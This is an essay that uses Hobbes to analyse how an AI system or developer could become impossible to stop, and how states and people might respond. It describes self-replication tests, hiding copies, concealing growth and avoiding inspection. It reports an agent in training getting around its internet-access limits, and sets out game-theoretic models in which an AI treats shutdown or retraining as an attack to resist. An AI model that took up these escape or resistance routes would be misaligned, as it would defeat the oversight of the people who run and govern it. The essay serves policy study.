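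A system might have both if it could copy itself and keep the copies running against its developer's wishes. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on the separate tasks this would take, such as obtaining computers and setting up a working copy. The best models could do many of the simpler tasks but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The institute did not consider them a credible threat at the time. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are far more capable, so these results don't show the limit of what systems can do now. But a system that passed every task separately might still fail to do them all in a row while people were trying to stop it.

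An AI system could hide more easily than it could rule. If it hid 50 copies of itself and investigators had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they would find all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time. But a copy on a stolen computer could do little on a large scale until it got much more hardware, which would make it easier to find.

Developers have recently shown that they can stop work on their own systems. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company had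 already stopped that agent's training run.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI still controlled the computers its models ran on and would stop some profitable work when it was worried enough. They are weaker evidence that a developer could stop a system that had prepared to resist being stopped, perhaps by putting copies of itself elsewhere. OpenAI also had to notice the problem first. If it had not caught the agent in September, it would not have had that reason to pause.

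### What developers depend on now

A company that controls a powerful AI system has weaknesses that the system lacks. Police can arrest its executives, a court can freeze its bank accounts, and its engineers can leave.

Governments also have legal powers over the models themselves, so no developer is yet above the law in the sense that Hobbes reserved for God. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for refusing.

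However, a legal power is only a right to be obeyed, which Charles I also had. Hobbes warns that sovereigns may favour a powerful subject because they fear the harm he could do, and Field explains how this encourages him and others to ask for more. A government whose army and tax offices ran on one company's systems might be very reluctant to fine it. The company would then be harder to threaten, even though the law had not changed.

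Developers also depend on a few suppliers, and rivals often depend on the same ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips they use, including chips that Google designs for itself, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing those chips. A few governments could therefore block a developer's expansion without attacking it. They could not so easily take away the chips it already had, which would work for several more years. And if the party that controlled the supply of chips used it to become the strongest, everyone else would be little safer.

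Competition restrains developers as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of about three months behind the best models overall. If that was right, rivals caught up with a leading developer fairly soon. But the estimate is a year old, and Epoch could compare only models that outsiders knew about. A rival whose model does as well on tests may also have far fewer chips, so it could run fewer copies and get much less work done.

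The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability, on some measure, doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead has a system about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If AI systems took over the research and capability began to double every month, the same lead would make its system eight times as capable. Even then, the developer would be safe from force only if it were stronger than all its rivals and the world's governments combined.

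A developer might find it easier to capture a government than to overcome it. The developer would then have the police, the courts and the legal powers over AI on its side. This is one reason Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about people inside AI companies as well as heads of state.

### What would count as a move towards invulnerability

Since an invulnerable agent has to be safe from both force and stealth, no single observation would prove that one existed. These would all be signs that other people were losing the means to stop one:

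- An AI system keeps running after its developer has tried to shut it down, and nobody can find or reach all the copies.
- Machines run and repair data centres and power stations, and eventually chip factories, without any human staff who could walk out.
- A government uses AI systems for much of its police or army, and one person or a small group can command them without anyone else being able to cancel the order.
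- A developer needs only a handful of employees to build and run its best system. This would probably happen before the army or the chip factories could do without people, and outsiders might be able to see it in hiring and payroll records.
- Rivals fall further behind the leading developer every year, even though they have plenty of money and chips.
- Officials stop enforcing the law against a developer because they are afraid of what it could do to them.
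- A state acquires defences that would reliably stop a nuclear attack, which would remove Fearon's reason for thinking that AI will leave states exposed to one another.

Some of these signs might be hard to see in time. A dictator who depends on his guards gains by looking invulnerable, because each guard is less likely to mutiny if he thinks the others won't. But a nearly invulnerable agent that others could still stop would usually gain by looking weak, because they would be most likely to stop it if they knew how strong it was about to become. People would therefore learn more about its power by inspecting its computers and counting the staff it still needed than by asking it.

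## What the others have reason to do before anyone is invulnerable

While an agent is still becoming invulnerable, other people can stop it or bargain with it, and Hobbes has harsh advice for them. In *De Cive* 1.14, he says that someone who has a weaker person in his power should make him give security for his future obedience. Releasing him without that security would "make him at once both an enemy, and a strong one". If the victor waits until the other is "full growne and strong", he can regain his advantage only through a fight he might lose.

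Hobbes was thinking of captives, sick people and children, who will at most become as strong as anyone else. A victor who lets them go still has a fair chance of beating them later. He would have no chance against an invulnerable agent, so the advice against letting them go applies much more strongly to an agent that could become invulnerable.

### The motive to strike first

Salib and Goldstein imagine humans and AI systems competing for a stock of resources. If they fight, they destroy a fifth of it, and each side has an equal chance of winning the rest. If the stock is 100, war has an expected value of 40 for each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40.

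Now suppose that the AI will be certain to win next year, though a war would still destroy 20. It will then accept no less than 80, so people can expect at most 20 if they wait. They do better to fight now, which gets them 40 on average. The AI would be willing to promise them 45 permanently, because it would keep 55. But next year it could get 80 by breaking the promise, so people have no reason to rely on it. They therefore fight, although both sides would have preferred the division of 45 and 55.

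Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian's view that Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find a similar danger in a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that the race is extremely dangerous if, as its supporters may assume, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states act rationally and put their survival first. One reason is that war between great powers becomes more likely. A state that expected to lose the race, and with it any chance of defending itself, would have a strong reason to attack before the race was over.

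A promise of peace does not remove this reason. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust, but only if the suspicion comes from something that happened after the promise, such as a new sign that the other party will not perform. He argues that a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from keeping his word.

Suppose some villagers and a growing agent promise not to attack each other. If the agent then grows much faster than anyone expected, the villagers have a new reason to fear it, and this voids the covenant. If they foresaw the growth when they promised, growth alone does not release them, and the covenant binds them to wait until they are helpless. Sensible villagers would therefore refuse to promise this, and the agent would understand their reason.

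The agent therefore has a motive to hide its growth, which also makes things worse for agents that are not growing. Suppose the villagers do not know whether their neighbour is growing. If it isn't, they can go on sharing the stock equally and keep 50. If it is, they will end up with 20. With a probability q that it is growing, they do better to fight now if

20q + 50(1 − q) < 40, that is, if q > 1/3.

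A harmless neighbour can avoid an attack by letting the villagers inspect its barns. A neighbour that is growing stronger would invite an attack by allowing an inspection, so the villagers can treat a refusal as evidence of growing strength. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems on the related ground that two sides find it harder to compromise when they cannot estimate each other's strength.

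Hobbes does not always recommend attacking someone who will grow strong. In *De Cive* 9.3 he considers a mother in the state of nature, who may raise her newborn or abandon him. If she raises him, Hobbes presumes that she does so on condition that he will not become her enemy when he is grown. She takes some risk, but her son will only ever be one man among many. A developer training an AI system that might become stronger than everybody needs security that would still work once it had.

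### Keeping every project open to attack

Rivals could prevent anyone from becoming invulnerable by staying able to wreck any attempt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect other states to derail the project. They might sabotage it secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

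Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are recommending attacks. They say that states already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's projects, and that governments should turn this into a stable system of deterrence. They contrast this system with calls to seize a monopoly through superintelligence and proposals that one actor use advanced AI to destroy everyone else's chips.

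MAIM would keep states equal in Hobbes's sense. A state might have much better AI than its rivals, but they could still attack its data centres, just as a weak man can kill a strong one in his sleep. States would not have to trust each other, and a state could remove the danger by damaging a building instead of conquering a country. Hobbes also gives some reason to think that states could live this way. He describes kings as standing "in the posture of Gladiators", with their weapons pointed at each other and their spies at work. But he adds that they protect their subjects' industry by doing so, and that their hostility therefore causes less misery than a war between individuals.

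The threat has to be fairly reliable. Suppose a finished project is worth 100 to a state and a wrecked one costs it 10. If s is the chance that its rivals succeed in wrecking it, the state should go ahead if

100(1 − s) − 10s > 0,

which is true unless s is above about 91 per cent. Rivals with three independent attempts, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, would wreck the project about 94 per cent of the time, so they would deter it. But if better security reduced each attempt to 30 per cent, they would succeed only about 66 per cent of the time, and the state should build.

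*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection, although it agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. AI-driven surveillance might expose saboteurs, and projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A leader would have to either bomb a rival that might have nuclear weapons or let it finish. If the rival did not believe the threat, it would keep building, and the leader would have to carry out the strike or give up.

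Deterrence also has to keep working. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, looks for ways to control AI that would last hundreds or thousands of years. It says mutual assured destruction does not meet this standard for nuclear weapons, because it prevents war only while we can treat the nuclear powers as rational. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year lasts a century on average. MAIM might still be worth having if people used that time to find something better.

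### Giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would change what an AI system gains by fighting. They set out its position under present law, and that of the people who own it, with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for the AI |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 for people, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

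An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have other goals. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment makes no difference, because it already expects to lose everything if people get their way.

The two sides could not solve the problem just by agreeing not to attack, because if either broke the agreement and won, no court would be left to hear the case. A legal right not to be deleted might not help either. For it to work, people would have to leave the AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, while keeping more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. They can do both if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999, because the two amounts add up to 4,000.

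Salib and Goldstein propose rights that would instead let AI systems make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and in their model it would be worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side would have more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. But if an agent gives each bargain 0.999 times the weight of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, the agent must give next year about 80 per cent of the weight it gives this year. With one a month, it must give next year about 99 per cent. So the proposal works much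 better if people and AI systems trade very often.

Even when trade is worth more, each side should attack if it expects the other to, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein answer that people should grant the rights early, before AI systems can threaten them. People could take everything a weak system produced, so sharing it would be credible evidence that they meant to cooperate later.

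The proposal works best for systems that people can no longer control but that could still lose a fight. Salib and Goldstein admit that it would fail with an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trade. Between these cases, the proposal could work even if people can't hurt the AI, but only if they remain useful to it in ways that it couldn't secure by force.

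An agent that is expected to become invulnerable could use the rights to reach that point. It could spend its earnings on computing power, improve itself and stop trading once it no longer had to. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would increase the danger if they let an AI of moderate power become overwhelmingly powerful, so they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Courts would set penalties by how much a breach had helped the AI gain power, even if the breach had done no harm yet.

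They also want people to keep some means of making it risky or damaging for an AI to attack. An off switch that worked only some of the time would do this. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might badly harm an AI while leaving people with most of their ordinary computers.

These measures might keep an AI within reach of the law for a long time, but somebody has to enforce the duties. A court can punish an AI that it catches growing a little too fast. If the AI hides its growth until it is invulnerable, the court can no more enforce these duties than it could enforce an agreement not to attack. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore depends on inspectors who can detect growth early and a power that can stop it.

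### Setting up a common power first

A common power would remove the suspicion that voids covenants, because it could compel both parties to keep their agreement. If that power could also stop anyone from becoming invulnerable, the others would have no need to strike first.

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for AI developers to pace their work, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did the same in an essay. Hobbes's second law of nature requires a developer to pace its work only if its rivals will too. A developer that slowed down alone might let a less careful one take the lead.

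States have the same worry, but racing may not always be in their interest. *The Selfish Moratorium* presents the conclusions of a game-theoretic paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), who find that under certain conditions even a selfish state does better to support a moratorium on superintelligence. As a simple illustration, suppose a state would gain 10 if it alone built superintelligence and kept control of it, but would lose 100 if it lost control. It should not build if it thinks the chance of losing control is above about 9 per cent, even if nobody else is building.

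A state that put the chance at 2 per cent would still build, so a moratorium needs enforcement. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban because so few companies can make advanced chips. A reader commenting on *AI governance needs a theory of victory* thinks controlling data centres might be enough for 10 or 20 years. After that, better algorithms might let people run dangerous systems on personal computers, and enforcers would have to control those too.

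Some writers would give the job of enforcement to AI. The post defines an "AI Leviathan" as "a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency" with the power to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible. It credits the idea to Nick Bostrom, who discussed a global enforcement agency in his book *Superintelligence*, and Samuel Hammond, who wrote a series of essays that began with the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The essay *Lev-AI-athan*, which discusses the idea in Hobbes's terms, repeats the post's definition word for word.

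Hammond opens by imagining cheap glasses that let anybody see through walls and clothes. They might help someone notice a friend's cancer, but they would be a disaster for privacy and security. Because the glasses would give everyone the same dangerous power at once, they strengthen Hobbes's ordinary case for a sovereign. The Convergence post focuses more on stopping people from building a system that could overpower everyone.

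Its AI Leviathan could come to power in two ways, which closely match Hobbes's two kinds of sovereign. Several states might set one up by agreement, or the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI might use it to stop everybody else. The post compares the second way to a proposal Bertrand Russell made soon after the bombing of Hiroshima. Russell thought the United States could use its temporary nuclear monopoly to make every country except its close allies disarm, and he expected any wars this required to be short. This was very nearly the advice of *De Cive* 1.14. The United States did not follow it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

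*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes a similar plan, in which the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and gains a dominant position. The plan is supposed to end in an "accountable" global power, but a dominant power doesn't have to account to anyone unless the others have kept some way to make it.

### A common power that nobody can stop

However, a common power strong enough to stop everyone from becoming invulnerable might itself be invulnerable. People would then have prevented one invulnerable agent by creating another, and Locke's warning about people who escape foxes by submitting to a lion would apply to them.

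How strong the common power has to be depends on when it acts. Suppose there are again four people with a strength of 2 each, and an agent whose strength will grow from 3 now to 5 next year and 9 the year after. A common power with a strength of 4 can stop the agent now, and if it later abuses the four, they can overthrow it, since their combined strength is 8. If it waits until next year, it will need a strength of 6, and the four will still be able to overthrow it. If it waits another year, it will need a strength of 10, and the four will be too weak to overthrow it.

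So if people act early enough, they do not have to choose between an invulnerable agent and an invulnerable sovereign. But three of the four people could overthrow the weaker common power when its strength is 4, and they might do so because they wanted to build a forbidden AI themselves. The common power also has to find the growing agent while the agent is small and has strong reason to hide.

Hobbes would object to letting subjects judge and punish their sovereign. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he argues that whoever can punish the sovereign is really a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, and so on without end. But this argument is about who has the right to judge. Hobbes's sovereign has the final right to judge and could still lose his power if enough people stopped obeying him. So people could give a common power the final say over AI while making sure that it still needed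 them to carry out its orders.

That safeguard would disappear if the common power replaced those people with loyal AI systems, as Forethought fears leaders could do. The common power would become a growing agent itself. By the argument in *De Cive* 1.14, the subjects would then have a reason to attack the common power early, and it would have a reason to suppress them first.

Hammond argues for a "bounded" Leviathan that people would still control. The Convergence post replies that these limits might make it worse at enforcement, and that malicious or foolish people might exploit them. States could reduce this second danger by dividing control. Suppose five states must approve its actions by majority vote, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a malicious government. The chance that at least three do is about 0.9 per cent. But this safeguard works only while the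 system and whoever runs it comply with the vote.

*Lev-AI-athan* suggests human oversight, fail-safes and "sunset clauses", which would end the system's authority after a fixed time. A sunset clause is a promise to give up power later, so if the system has become invulnerable by then, the clause is no more secure than any other promise made before an agent grew strong. A fail-safe is better security if people can use it without the system's cooperation. They would have to test it regularly and be willing to shut the system down at once by some other means if the fail-safe ever stopped working.

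People may also find that they have no common power when they need one. *The Shattered Leviathan* quotes Bullock, Hammond and Krier, who think that human-level AI could push societies towards either a "despotic Leviathan", with much greater powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", where states lose their legitimacy as AI makes private groups more powerful. *The Shattered Leviathan* adds a third danger, from people who want to destroy the state rather than capture it. A common power that its subjects could easily overthrow would also be easier for these people to destroy. This counts against making it very weak, but not against making it depend on many people, since a few fanatics cannot easily persuade them all to stop cooperating.

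### Two agents whom nobody can threaten

A different plan would protect everybody instead of keeping everybody exposed. The Convergence post discusses "defensive acceleration", Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin's term for developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. If it worked completely, no one could threaten anyone. People would still be equals, but the weakest could no longer kill the strongest.

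The post points out that it can be hard to predict whether a technology will help attackers or defenders, and that companies seeking profit may not develop the right ones. The order in which states get these technologies can also be dangerous. The first state with a perfect shield could attack others without fear until they had shields too, so its rivals might attack before the shield was finished. It could reassure them by giving them the shield at the same time, but it would then lose its advantage.

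If two agents did become invulnerable, neither would have to obey the other. Hobbes says the same of two omnipotent beings in a note to *De Cive* 15.7, and infers that people are subject to God because they are not omnipotent themselves. He likewise reads the warning to Saint Paul not to "kick against the pricks" as a reminder that Paul was too weak to resist.

Two agents can't both have irresistible power as Hobbes defines it, because each would have to be able to overcome the other. But both could be invulnerable, like the rulers of two castles that no one can storm or enter by stealth. Neither would have Hobbes's main reason to set up a sovereign, which is fear for his life, and no third party could force them to accept one. They might still fight over the land between the castles, since competition and glory can cause quarrels even between people who are safe. Neither could end such a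 war by victory, which Hobbes also said of war among equals. Fear of death made his equals want peace, but these two would want it only if they lost more by fighting than the land was worth.

The villagers on that land could be better or worse off than under one ruler. If they can move from one castle to the other, each ruler who wants their work has to treat them well enough to keep them. A ruler who takes 8 sacks out of every 10 will lose his farmers to one who takes 6. But if neither ruler can keep the other out of the fields, either can take the grain the other leaves for next year's planting. Both then have a reason to take the whole harvest at once, which a single ruler who thought about next year would not do.

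The rulers could avoid that waste by dividing the fields between them and agreeing not to take in each other's farmers. Each could punish a breach by raiding the other's fields, so they might well keep the agreement without a sovereign. The villagers would then have nowhere to go, and neither ruler would need to ask whether they accepted the terms.
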